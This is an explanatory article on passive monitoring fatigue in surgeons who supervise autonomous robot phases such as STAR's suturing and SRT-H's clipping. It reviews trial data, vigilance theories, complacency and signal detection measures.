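# Passive monitoring fatigue in surgeons supervising autonomous phases of an operation

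## What the surgeon does while a robot sutures or dissects

Passive monitoring fatigue is the tiredness and loss of engagement that can build up in a person who watches an automated process with little or nothing to do. Most research on it concerns laboratory watching tasks and automated driving, and surgery is a newer setting. An autonomous phase is a part of an operation that a robot performs while nobody steers its instruments. A few experimental systems can place a row of stitches, or clip and cut a duct, in this way. The supervising surgeon watches the robot, approves its plans, and can stop it or take over.

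When a robot begins a row of stitches after a surgeon has dissected by hand for an hour, the surgeon's hands are free. Whether the surgeon can also rest largely depends on what the robot leaves for the surgeon to do, and existing systems differ a lot on that. A surgeon who is free to look away for twenty minutes can come back fresher, but one who has to watch the whole time may be less able to deal with trouble at the end of the row than at the start.

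### Levels of autonomy and kinds of fatigue

Engineers grade surgical robots by how much of the task the machine carries out and how many of the choices it makes. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, use a scale from earlier reviews that runs from 0 to 5:

- Level 0: the surgeon steers every movement. The da Vinci robot, whose instruments follow a surgeon's hands at a console, is the familiar case. This is teleoperation.
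- Level 1: the surgeon still steers continuously, with some mechanical guidance from the robot.
- Level 2: the robot performs a specific task, such as a running suture, once a human starts it.
- Level 3: the system generates strategies for the task, and a human chooses among them or approves one.
- Level 4: the system makes medical decisions under the eye of a qualified doctor.
- Level 5: the robot does the whole operation and needs no human.

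The definitions of the upper levels overlap. Saeidi and colleagues also quote a second set, in which a level 4 robot carries out complete procedures on plans that a human has approved, which closely resembles level 3 in the first set. For fatigue, the exact level matters less than whether someone has to watch. The surgeon has to watch at levels 2 to 4, because at levels 0 and 1 the surgeon is busy moving the tools, and at level 5 nobody needs to watch. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) calls this middle range supervised autonomy, in which the surgeon oversees the operation and gives high-level commands while the robot executes the motions.

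The surgeon in the example could be tired in three ways at once. Active fatigue comes from long, demanding control of a task, such as an hour of careful dissection. Passive fatigue comes from watching a task that requires little or no action. Sleepiness is the drive to sleep. Lost sleep or the time of day causes it, and monotony can expose it. A surgeon on the second night of a run of calls may feel fine while dissecting and start to nod off when the robot takes over. The distinction matters because an autonomous phase could ease active fatigue from the previous hour while passive fatigue sets in.

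The surgeon's role is to be ready to take over from the robot. In a takeover, the surgeon resumes control, either because the system requests it or on their own initiative. Readiness is the ability to notice a problem, understand it and act well in the time available. A surgeon can be alert but not ready, for instance after losing track of which stitch the robot has reached.

### Supervising a row of stitches

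The best-documented example of the job comes from the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, which sews two cut ends of bowel back together (an anastomosis). In the version that Saeidi and colleagues tested through small openings in the abdomen, one robot arm carries a motorised suturing tool and a second carries the cameras. A person whom they call only "the operator" sits at a screen showing a two-dimensional picture of the tissue. The endoscope that supplies this picture also measures the tissue's shape by projecting stripes of light onto it. The normal view drops out during each measurement because the stripes could confuse the operator.

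A surgeon cuts the bowel and hangs the two ends in position, and the team fixes fluorescent markers at the corners of the tissue. The operator then starts a planning sequence. The software waits for a pause in the patient's breathing, images the still tissue, and generates two suture plans. It filters out noise, predicts whether the tool would collide with the tissue, and warns the operator if the predicted overlap is too large. The operator chooses between evenly spaced stitches and the same plan with extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent.

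Once the operator approves a plan, the robot moves to the first point, drives the needle through, waits while a human assistant clears the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight. The cameras then image the tissue again. If any marker has moved more than 3 mm, which is over half the width of the tool's jaw, the old plan would put stitches in the wrong place, and the operator sees a message to start a new one. If no marker has moved that far, the operator sees a message that the old plan is still usable, and the cycle repeats for the next stitch.

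The system prompts the operator about all of these events, but not about a missed stitch. The tool has no sensor to detect whether both layers of bowel are inside its jaw when the needle fires. If the needle catches only one layer or lands off target, the operator has to see it on the screen, interrupt the plan, shift the tool slightly through the interface and repeat the stitch. This is a silent failure, an error that the automation does not announce. Saeidi and colleagues intend to add the missing sensor and write that it would take one monitoring task away from the operator. Until then, the operator can answer prompts by staying more or less within earshot, but to catch a bad stitch has to look at the right moment every time, and the needle takes half a second to go through.

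The operator had more to do with an earlier version of the robot, which Shademan and colleagues described in 2016. That version worked in open surgery, on bowel that a fixture held steady outside the body. It offered a single straight-line plan, did not suggest when to re-plan and did not monitor its own tool for failure. The operator had to monitor every sub-step of every stitch. Saeidi and colleagues report that the 2016 robot completed 57.8% of its sutures with no adjustment, and they compare this with more than 83% of "the suturing task" for the new one.

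The 83% is the share of stitches that the robot placed correctly at the first attempt in phantoms (artificial bowels), not a share of time or decisions. It comes from 118 stitches and 20 corrections, or 83.05%. The spread of the data implies that a few stitches needed more than one correction, so the true share would be slightly higher. In live pigs, the same robot managed 66.28%. Saeidi and colleagues do not state which kind of tissue the 57.8% comes from. If it was artificial, the improvement is about 25 percentage points. If it was living bowel, the improvement is closer to 8 points, and the operator's load of silent failures fell much less than the difference between 57.8% and 83% suggests.

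| STAR, 2022 version | Phantom bowel | Live pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5 | 4 |
| Stitches | 118 | 86 |
| Corrections by the operator | 20 | 29 |
| Corrections at corner stitches | 12 | 14 |
| Mean completion time | 55.41 min | 62.03 min |
| Time for re-planning and supervision | 19.66 min | 18.7 min |
| Same task by hand, laparoscopic | 51.08 min (4 samples) | 25.6 min (1 animal) |
| Same task by teleoperated robot | 31.96 min (4 samples) | no comparison |
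| Average interval between corrections (arithmetic) | 14 min | 8.6 min |

The robot was slower than the surgeons in most of these comparisons, but it spaced its stitches more evenly, and on phantoms it needed fewer repeat attempts per stitch than surgeons did with either technique. The last line of the table, the most relevant to the operator, shows that in pigs a problem only the operator could fix arose about once every nine minutes. Saeidi and colleagues list several reasons that living tissue was harder, including swelling that kept the bowel from fitting in the jaw, leaks of the gas that holds the abdomen open, and a tool that flexed against its port. About half of the corrections in pigs, and more than half on phantoms, came at corners, so an operator who knew this could have watched most closely as the robot approached one.

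In the pig trials, the operator also had to approve each firing of the needle as an extra safety measure. With 86 stitches in about four hours of robot time, this meant an approval roughly every three minutes, on top of the plans and corrections. On the phantoms, the robot fired without approval. The experimenters disturbed the tissue three times per sample, which led to some re-planning, but between those moments the operator watched a robot that mostly worked correctly. The phantom trials therefore came closer to the conditions for passive fatigue than the pig trials did.

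Saeidi and colleagues define "supervision" as the time spent adjusting the robot's position after a faulty attempt, and elsewhere also include approving plans. In the pigs, supervision took 10.2 minutes per operation and planning took another 8.5. For the remaining 43 minutes or so, the robot sewed and moved while the operator watched and approved needle firings. This was also supervision in the ordinary sense of the word, and it is the part that could tire the operator.

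### Supervising clips and cuts

A second system shows how the surgeon's job changes when the robot catches its own mistakes. SRT-H, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), automated the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips the two tubes that connect the gallbladder to the body and cuts between the clips. It is a pair of neural networks that drive a da Vinci robot, which surgeons normally steer by hand.

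In the system described by the news account *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the upper network processes the five most recent camera frames every three seconds. It produces the next step in words (such as "grab gallbladder"), a flag for whether a correction is necessary and, if so, a corrective instruction. The lower network turns whichever instruction applies into about two seconds of movement. According to the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the researchers trained the system to make corrections by deliberately putting the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrating how to recover.

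The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight pig gallbladders, which were new to the system and had been removed from the animals. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the sequence takes minutes and that the robot coped when the researchers changed its starting position and stained the tissue with blood-like dye. In a preliminary comparison, it was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon. It corrected itself six times per procedure on average, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*.

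Kim and colleagues describe the runs as fully autonomous, without human intervention. Nobody had to correct the robot, but the system paused for people to load new clips and to swap the cutter for the clip applier, tasks a nurse would normally do. These pauses come at fixed points in the sequence and require manual work more than judgement. They might well keep a person awake, but they give no practice in spotting a bad clip.

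When STAR missed a stitch, the operator had to correct it, and each operation on the phantoms had four corrections in 55 minutes. SRT-H made errors more often, about six in a much shorter time, but corrected all of them itself. The surgeon watching it sees a clip applier drift toward both tubes, then back off and take one. The surgeon still has to catch any error that the upper network fails to flag, which may look just like the others on screen for the first few seconds. Stepping in at every wobble means doing the robot's job, but waiting to see whether it recovers uses up time that a takeover would need.

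It is hard to judge from the published figures how often such a slip would occur. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports 95% accuracy for the correction flag. At one flag every three seconds, the same accuracy during an operation would mean about one wrong flag a minute, and since all eight runs succeeded, nearly all of those must have been harmless. Eight successes are limited evidence of reliability, because a system that fails in 31% of operations would still complete eight in a row about one time in twenty. The gallbladders also did not bleed or move with breathing. A supervisor therefore remains necessary, and on their project page the developers call for systems that a person can easily interrupt and guide, for instance by speaking a correction.

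### What the newest systems add, and what hospitals use

Work published in 2026 tested learned robot control in living animals for very short periods. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) recorded a surgeon's hand-held instruments during appendix removals in four live rabbits and trained a robot controller on the recordings. They then tested the controller on four more live rabbits, with current running to the electrosurgical instrument that divides the tissue. The robot completed the operation in three of the four.

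The surgeon was closely involved. The software was supposed to recognise from the video which phase the operation had reached (approach, lift, approach for the cut, cut), but this failed with the endoscope in use, so the surgeon selected each phase by pressing a key. The robot could apply current only when five conditions were met at the same time, one of them an operator's interlock, and the surgeon could take back control. Each run lasted between 15 and 34 seconds. Half a minute is too short for passive fatigue to develop, and a surgeon who must press a key at each phase is barely passive. If autonomous phases stay this short and require this much input from the surgeon, monitoring fatigue may turn out to be a small problem.

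Other recent projects are still in laboratory testing. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) presents a two-armed robot that suctions blood and seals a bleeding surface on a spleen outside the body. Over seven injuries, it covered an average of 82.9% of the bleeding surface. Its developers call supervised autonomy a necessary intermediate step for a task this critical. In a patient, someone would have to see what the robot had missed and decide whether it mattered. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) addresses the removal of a kidney tumour and describes tumour resection as a largely unexplored field for autonomy in soft tissue.

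*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports two gallbladder removals in live pigs, in which a senior surgeon controlled humanoid robots from a console throughout. Despite their striking appearance, the robots had no autonomy (level 0), so the surgeon's fatigue in such an operation would be active rather than passive.

Surgeons steer the robot themselves in nearly all robotic surgery in hospitals. This includes da Vinci procedures, and Yee and colleagues cite a figure of about 3.15 million of those worldwide in 2025. Yip and Das pointed out in 2017 that the da Vinci was already capable of autonomous motion but was not approved for it. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* still puts most commercial systems at level 0 autonomy. Another review, *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, finds that surgeons keep authority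 over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeover.

Autonomous robots are in clinical use, mostly where the target holds its shape. ROBODOC, which Yip and Das describe, mills a cavity in bone for a knee implant. The software builds a cutting plan from a scan, and the surgeon checks the plan and supervises while the machine cuts. Bone does not deform, so the plan still fits when the patient is on the table. CyberKnife aims beams of radiation at a tumour and tracks the patient's movement with repeated X-rays. The surgeon again adjusts the plan beforehand and then supervises its execution. Suturing bowel is very different, because the tissue shifts between stitches and a supervisor may have to re-plan several times in an hour. But these two systems are probably the closest examples in routine practice of a surgeon monitoring a machine that follows a fixed plan.

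At least one soft-tissue procedure is an exception. *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery* cites Aquablation, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, as a case in which a robot can complete an operation autonomously after a human has supplied the images and the plan. Autonomous suturing and dissection in patients are still some way off. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* names STAR, which was tested in four pigs, as the most advanced preclinical example, and predicts that breathing motion and the nearness of the great vessels will delay similar autonomy in the chest.

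### What the trials recorded

Yip and Das make surgeons' fatigue one of their main arguments for autonomy. They write that overworked surgeons are less attentive and make more errors, and their table of strengths and weaknesses lists humans as prone to "fatigue, tremor, inattention" and robots as untiring. The argument is sound for tremor, since the robot now holds the needle, but it's weaker for inattention because levels 2 to 4 still rely on a human in the room to notice things.

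Saeidi and colleagues also name lower operator workload as an aim of the new STAR and, later, as a benefit of autonomy. They measured stitch spacing, bite depth, completion time, corrections, leak pressure and healing, but not the operator's workload or fatigue, and they do not report how long the operator took to react to a bad stitch. Autonomy may reduce workload, and studies of surgeons with autonomous assistance address that question directly, but the STAR data can't show whether it does. Kim and colleagues recorded the robot's successes, time and self-corrections. Their robot never needed human intervention, so they had no reason to test a person supervising it. Yee and colleagues scored whether the robot finished.

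The count of corrections also leaves out any bad stitches that the operator overlooked. Such a stitch would be recorded as a success at the first attempt, unless it showed up later in the finished seam. Two of the four pigs' repaired bowels gave way at pressures of 0.23 and 0.12 psi, while the other two and the hand-sewn control held to 1.2 psi, the limit of the test. The published results don't link the weak seams to an overlooked stitch, but they can't rule one out because nobody scored the operator's misses separately from the robot's.

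An operator who has to correct a third of the stitches has good reason to keep watching, but that reason will weaken as the robots improve. At the pace of the pig trials, the supervisor of a robot that misplaced one stitch in a hundred would have an error to catch about once in five hours of suturing, or less than once in every four operations.

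## Theories of why watching tires people

A surgeon who watches five hours of autonomous suturing may well miss the one bad stitch, and psychologists disagree about why. If watching uses up attention, the surgeon needs rest and a clearer picture, but if watching requires too little attention, rest may not help much and the surgeon needs something to do. Researchers developed these theories from laboratory watching tasks and studies of driving, so any prediction about surgeons is an extrapolation.

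### Active and passive fatigue

Desmond and Hancock distinguished active from passive fatigue in a 2001 chapter, *Active and passive fatigue states*. Most earlier research had studied people who kept their eyes and hands busy for a long time. *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2013) quotes the chapter's definition of passive fatigue as the result of "system monitoring with either rare or even no overt perceptual-motor requirements". The two kinds of fatigue differ in how often the person has to act. Desmond and Hancock expected automation to move drivers from active to passive fatigue, and the same reasoning applies to a surgeon who hands the needle to a robot.

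*Do road users get tired sooner when workload is low?*, part of a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, attributes passive fatigue to having too little to do rather than too little to see. A surgeon watching a magnified view of moving bowel has plenty to look at but doesn't need to act, so a vivid picture may not protect against this fatigue.

The main sign of passive fatigue is a loss of what Saxby and colleagues call task engagement, which combines energy, interest and concentration. Active fatigue tends to bring distress instead. To explain why acting protects people, they draw on the psychologist Hockey's idea that people have to keep a goal active in mind and that it fades during monotonous work. When a gust pushes a car sideways, the driver has to steer, which revives the goal. Tissue slipping out of the forceps probably does the same for a surgeon who is dissecting.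 Someone who only monitors has to keep the goal active without such reminders.

How quickly passive fatigue develops is uncertain. The 2001 chapter describes it as developing over several hours, whereas Saxby and colleagues saw engagement fall in simulated drives lasting under an hour. If the longer estimate were right, supervising a single row of stitches would rarely take long enough to cause passive fatigue.

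The model describes passive fatigue and its causes but doesn't specify what happens to attention. Researchers who agree that a surgeon has passive fatigue can therefore disagree about what is wrong with the surgeon's attention. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) defines passive fatigue as the depletion of attentional resources by an undemanding task. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) places it at the low-load end of a curve on which people perform best under a moderate load.

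An example helps to compare the theories of attention that might fill this gap. A surgeon dissects by hand for an hour, and then a robot sews the bowel for 30 minutes without trouble, placing 10 to 13 stitches at STAR's pace. Then a vessel beside the seam starts to bleed, and blood spreads across the screen. The surgeon has to notice the blood, stop the robot, take over the instruments and find the vessel. Noticing the bleeding and dealing with it make different demands on the surgeon, and the theories differ on which of the two is impaired by watching.

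### Resource depletion

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that watching is hard work because it draws on a limited supply of attentional resources. In their account, every judgement about whether something is normal uses some of that supply, and a watching task allows no pause to replenish it, so the person starts to miss things. Psychologists used to think that watching was easy work and that people missed things because their arousal fell.

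Warm and colleagues support this with ultrasound studies of blood flow in the brain, which they interpret as evidence that resources change as performance declines. They also cite participants' reports of becoming less engaged and more distressed during such tasks, especially difficult ones. Helton and Russell (2015) specify that the theory concerns particular executive resources closely related to working memory, not a general loss of willpower. This suggests that a surgeon who has to remember how the earlier stitches looked to judge the next one would tire sooner than one who can judge each stitch from the picture alone.

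If the depletion theory is right, the surgeon in the example has less attention at minute 30 than at the start. The surgeon would notice the blood late and still be short of attention while trying to control the bleeding. The shortage should do more harm at that second stage, because finding a vessel under blood is harder than noticing the blood. If the earlier hour of dissection drew on the same resources, the surgeon would have even less attention left, because watching the robot would not have restored them.

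One reason for doubt is that a robot gives its supervisor far fewer judgements to make than a laboratory task does. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (Luna, Tortajada and colleagues, 2022) analysed a task with 480 trials in 33 minutes. A surgeon supervising robotic suturing sees about a dozen stitches in that time. But a conscientious surgeon also watches the thread, the tissue and the tool between stitches, which may be just as tiring.

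### Underload and mindlessness

Underload is a level of demand too low to keep a person engaged. Hemmerich and colleagues describe two versions of underload theory. In the mindlessness version, monotony leads to boredom, and the person gradually stops putting effort into the task and carries on automatically. In the mind-wandering version, the person's attention also turns to their own thoughts. McWilliams and Ward suggest that people may let their minds wander partly to keep boredom away.

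The surgeon in the example might be looking straight at the screen while planning the next operation. On this theory, the surgeon has as much attention as ever but has directed it elsewhere, so the main risk is a delay in noticing. Blood that covers the screen is hard to ignore, and after a few moments spent working out where the robot has got to, the surgeon should be able to control the bleeding about as well as usual. A slow ooze at the edge of the picture would be more dangerous than a spurt, because it might not interrupt the surgeon's thoughts.

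A surgeon whose mind wanders from boredom can look the same to an observer as one who is mentally exhausted. The theories differ on what would happen if the monitoring became harder. An exhausted surgeon would do worse, while a bored one might do better, at least until the task became too demanding.

### Malleable attentional resources

The accounts above treat a person's attentional capacity as fixed. Young and Stanton (2002), in *Attention and automation*, propose that it shrinks to fit a low workload. They explored the idea with a driving simulator in a companion paper, *Malleable attentional resources theory*, and used eye movements to judge whether capacity had changed. Young and Birrell, in *Task pre-loading*, write that once capacity has shrunk, any sudden increase in demand will exceed it, even if the operator could ordinarily have coped.

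In the example, the surgeon may see the blood at once, because noticing it takes little attention. The trouble starts a few seconds later, when the surgeon has to stop the robot, take the controls, clear the blood, look for the vessel and talk to the anaesthetist at the same time. The surgeon could have managed this during the dissection, when the work was already demanding, but not after half an hour of watching.

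The theory that attentional capacity shrinks during easy tasks could explain lapses that appear in less than half an hour. Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, cite earlier studies in which drivers performed worse after only a few minutes of automation, which seems too soon for fatigue. They consider shrinking capacity a possible explanation, but note that people may also put less effort into an easy task. The two are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. The difference would matter to a patient, because a surgeon can choose to try harder but presumably can't increase their capacity at will.

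How much this shrinkage matters in surgery depends on how quickly capacity grows back. A delay of a second or two would hardly matter, but a delay of a minute could be serious. In *Effects of warned and unwarned demand transitions on vigilance performance and stress*, Helton, Shaw and colleagues (2008) changed the demands of a watching task partway through. Participants became more distressed and performed less consistently, but not worse overall. This is some evidence against a strong version of the theory, although switching to a harder watching task is a much smaller jump than going from watching to handling a haemorrhage.

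### Resource control

Thomson, Besner and Smilek reviewed the evidence for depletion and for mind wandering in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015) and concluded that neither explains all the findings on its own. They combine parts of both. The paper *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* breaks their theory down into six claims:

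- A person has a finite amount of attention, which the task and unrelated thoughts have to share.
- Unrelated thoughts reduce what is available for the task.
- The mind naturally tends towards such thoughts, so they are always pulling attention away.
- Executive control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and hold back distractions, directs attention to the task.
- Executive control weakens with time on task.
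- Mind wandering does no harm as long as the task leaves attention to spare.

Suppose, for illustration, that supervising the robot properly takes 60% of the surgeon's attention. At minute 5, thoughts about the next patient take up 20%, and the surgeon misses nothing. By minute 30 they take up 55%, which leaves 45% for a job that needs 60%, and the surgeon starts to miss things. The surgeon's total attention stays the same throughout. When the bleeding starts, the surgeon suddenly needs nearly all of it for the patient.

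Whether the surgeon can regain executive control quickly depends on why it weakened. According to the theory as Hemmerich and colleagues describe it, control declines because people adopt less effortful strategies once they learn that what they are watching for is rare. They call this explanation somewhat abstract. If it is right, heavy bleeding should restore control quickly, because the surgeon no longer has reason to expect an uneventful operation. If control is slow to recover for some other reason, the surgeon would stay distractible during the emergency.

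Luna and colleagues tested the theory on data from 589 people and found that executive control weakened as detection got worse, but the link was small. Participants whose control held up still missed more as time went on. Luna and colleagues suggest motivation as one of the missing factors. *Reconceptualizing mind wandering from a switching perspective* also describes the theory as linking mind wandering to a fall in motivation or effort.

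Hemmerich and colleagues describe a related proposal based on motivation, the opportunity-cost model, in which people unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing a task against the chance to do something more rewarding. A surgeon has a legal and moral duty to the patient on the table, so the benefit of watching is much greater than for a volunteer who looks at shapes on a screen. The model therefore gives some reason to expect a smaller decline in surgeons. Hancock argues that the decline is largely a product of laboratories, which impose a watch that nobody would choose. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, because drivers and military observers also get worse at noticing things over time outside the laboratory. Supervising a robot has something in common with both laboratory and real-world watching, because the surgeon cares about the result but can't choose the robot's pace.

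### Where the theories disagree

The bleeding example alone would not distinguish the four theories, because they all predict some kind of trouble at minute 30. Their predictions differ more when the details change, and the table gives a plausible prediction from each theory.

| Change to the example | Depletion | Mindlessness | Malleable resources | Resource control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding starts at minute 3 | Close to normal response | Close to normal response | Response already impaired | Close to normal response |
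| Clearer picture of each stitch | Helps | May make boredom worse | May shrink capacity further | Helps, because wandering does less harm |
| Small extra task while watching | Uses up more attention | Helps | Helps | Helps if it keeps the surgeon interested |
| Five minutes of rest before the bleeding | Helps | Helps if it breaks the monotony | Helps little, because rest is also undemanding | Helps if it restores control |

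The depletion and boredom theories are the hardest for designers of surgical robots to reconcile. A display that highlights every doubtful stitch would clearly help if monitoring depletes a surgeon's attention, but it would take away some of the little work that keeps a bored surgeon involved. A small extra task would help a bored surgeon stay involved but would further tire a depleted one.

Matthews and Desmond, in *Task-induced fatigue states and simulated driving performance*, described a way to test two explanations of fatigue. They reasoned that if fatigue is a loss of attentional resources, it should impair performance most when the task is demanding. If tired people instead fail to match their effort to the task, fatigue should impair performance most when the task is easy. Saxby and colleagues favour the second explanation for passive fatigue, but only tentatively, because they did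 not vary the workload in the part of their experiment that measured performance.

Which theory applies may also depend on the robot. Solís-Marcos and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that underload and vigilance are different conditions, because a vigilance task is demanding and stressful even though little happens. Spotting a bad stitch on STAR's screen is hard, so depletion seems a reasonable explanation for misses there. A surgeon who watches SRT-H place clips and correct its own mistakes has an easier view and almost nothing to contribute, which is closer to underload.

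Some researchers try to reconcile the two sides with the curve mentioned earlier, on which both very low and very high loads harm performance. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study in which people kept up their performance only at an intermediate load, but add that the effect doesn't always replicate. Nobody can say in advance where on the curve a particular surgeon and robot would fall, which makes it hard to apply and lets researchers fit it to nearly any result afterwards.

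### Complacency and the cases left to people

A surgeon who is neither tired nor bored can also miss a problem through complacency, which means checking the automation less because they trust it. Parasuraman and Manzey, in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), find that complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A fresh surgeon could be complacent in the first minute of an operation if the same robot had performed well in the previous fifty operations.

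A surgeon may be right to check a robot's work only some of the time. When the robot almost never misplaces a stitch, the surgeon may do more good by checking the patient's blood pressure than by inspecting another stitch. But a surgeon who checks only some of the time will miss some of the errors, and can't know beforehand which stitches will be bad.

Automation bias, in which a person follows bad advice from a machine, is closely related to complacency. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined the first failure after a run of correct performance. They associate automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice. An operator supervising STAR would show automation bias by accepting a false message that the old suture plan was still usable, and complacency by overlooking a bad stitch because no message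 appeared.

Giving a bored surgeon a second task to relieve underload creates the competition for attention that Parasuraman and Manzey link to complacency. The safest choice is probably a task that makes the surgeon look at the stitches, such as rating the depth of each one. Dictating notes would keep the surgeon awake but take their eyes off the bowel.

Lisanne Bainbridge described a different problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to handle the rare and difficult cases with less practice than before, because the machine does the routine work that builds and maintains skill. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so the situation requires more skill than normal operation does.

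STAR fits this description fairly well, since many of its corrections were at the difficult corner stitches. A surgeon who relied on such a robot for years would sew few ordinary stitches by hand and would mostly take over for awkward ones in swollen tissue. Being rested and fully attentive would not make up for the lack of practice.

### Three explanations for one missed stitch

Suppose the robot's needle catches only one layer of bowel at a corner, 40 minutes into the row of stitches. No alarm sounds, nobody corrects the stitch, and the seam leaks two days later. Passive fatigue would explain the miss if the surgeon was looking at the screen but their mind had wandered after 40 minutes of watching. Complacency would explain it if the surgeon was wide awake but talking to a trainee, because every stitch so far had been good. Bainbridge's problem would explain it if the surgeon watched the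 needle closely but didn't recognise the bad stitch, because the tissue was swollen and they had not sewn a corner by hand for a year.

A video of the bowel would look the same whether the surgeon missed a problem because of fatigue, complacency or lack of skill, so an investigator would need to look for patterns across many operations. Misses from fatigue should become more common as the watch goes on and less common after an effective break. Complacency should grow with the robot's record of success and drop sharply after a visible failure, regardless of how long the surgeon has been watching. Misses from lack of skill should occur mostly on difficult stitches and among surgeons who are out of practice, and they could happen in the first minute.

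Fatigue and complacency are very hard to separate within a single quiet operation, because every minute of watching that could tire the surgeon also adds to the robot's record of success. One test would be to bring in, at minute 40, a rested colleague who has supervised the same robot many times. If the colleague misses the same faulty stitch as the surgeon, tiredness from that watch can't explain the colleague's error, but too much trust in the robot could.

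## Laboratory experiments on sustained watching

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides when a fault appears, and so can compare how often people miss one after five minutes and after fifty. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1940s. They usually find that people detect fewer targets, or respond to them more slowly, as a watch goes on. This decline in performance is called the vigilance decrement, and it doesn't prove that anyone is tired. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though explaining it remains a central problem after more than 75 years.

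### Mackworth's clock

Research on sustained watching began during the Second World War, when British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching a radar screen for small blips. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Research Council volume, these observers were well trained and clearly motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he built a simplified display called the Clock Test. A pointer moved round a dial in steps, and volunteers had to report each time it jumped two steps at once. These double jumps are rare. A recent computer version, used in *Cervical transcutaneous vagal nerve stimulation (ctVNS) improves human cognitive performance*, has 12 in half an hour.

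In the two-hour watches that Mackworth reported in 1948, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more gradually. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also cites a survey of later experiments in which the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Detection can decline much faster when the task is difficult. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which people watch a stream of images and respond to the few that stay on screen for 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8. Detection drops within three minutes. An hour of robotic suturing is therefore long enough for detection to decline, even if passive fatigue takes several hours to develop, as Desmond and Hancock suggested.

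Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch or feedback on performance reduced or abolished it, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment with a similar clock, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. The benefit of short breaks counts against the idea that rest helps little because it is as undemanding as watching. However, this evidence concerns only whether people notice a signal, and the theory of shrinking capacity is mainly about what happens after they notice it.

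### Discrimination, reluctance and lapses

A person who detects fewer signals late in a watch may have become worse at telling signals from normal events, or may tell them apart as well as before but want to be surer before reporting one. Researchers can use signal detection theory to separate these two explanations by counting both hits (reports of a real signal) and false alarms (reports of a signal when there was none).

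The theory assumes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence for a fault. Bad stitches give more evidence than good ones on average, but the amounts overlap, so the watcher needs a threshold (the criterion) above which to report a fault. If discrimination gets worse, hits fall and false alarms rise. If the watcher raises the threshold, both fall. Two formulas turn the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F into separate measures of discrimination and reluctance:

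d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A larger d' means better discrimination. A c of zero means the watcher has no bias toward or against reporting, and a positive c means the watcher is reluctant to report.

A hypothetical supervisor judges 100 bad stitches and 1,000 good ones early in a very long watch, and the same numbers again late in it. Early on, the supervisor flags 90 of the bad stitches and wrongly flags 100 of the good ones, which gives a sensitivity of d' = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56 and a response bias of c = 0. Late in the watch, the supervisor catches only 80 of the bad stitches. The late false-alarm rate helps determine whether the supervisor has become less able to tell bad stitches from good ones, less willing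 to flag stitches, or both.

| Invented example | Bad stitches flagged (of 100) | Good stitches flagged (of 1,000) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 90 | 100 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Late, poorer discrimination | 80 | 200 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Late, greater reluctance | 80 | 43 | 2.56 | 0.44 |
| Late, attention absent for a ninth of the watch | 80 | 89 | 2.19 | 0.25 |

The patient is equally badly off in all three late cases, but the remedies differ. A supervisor who can no longer tell a bad stitch from a good one needs relief or a better picture. A reluctant supervisor notices a doubtful stitch but lets it pass. A firm rule to stop the robot whenever in doubt might be enough to prevent that.

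The last row of the table is a lapse, in which the person briefly stops taking in the display and so makes neither correct reports nor false alarms. The supervisor in this row judges as well as ever while paying attention, but d' and c calculated from those counts would make them appear both less discriminating and more reluctant to report. McCarley and Yamani tested for lapses in 2021 by varying the strength of the signal. A person who is attending should catch nearly every strong signal, so misses of strong signals point to lapses. According to Klein and Feltmate, all three causes contributed to the results, with discrimination getting worse, reluctance increasing and lapses becoming more frequent. A later analysis applied the same method to a large dataset from another attention test and found that lapses accounted for the apparent loss of discrimination.

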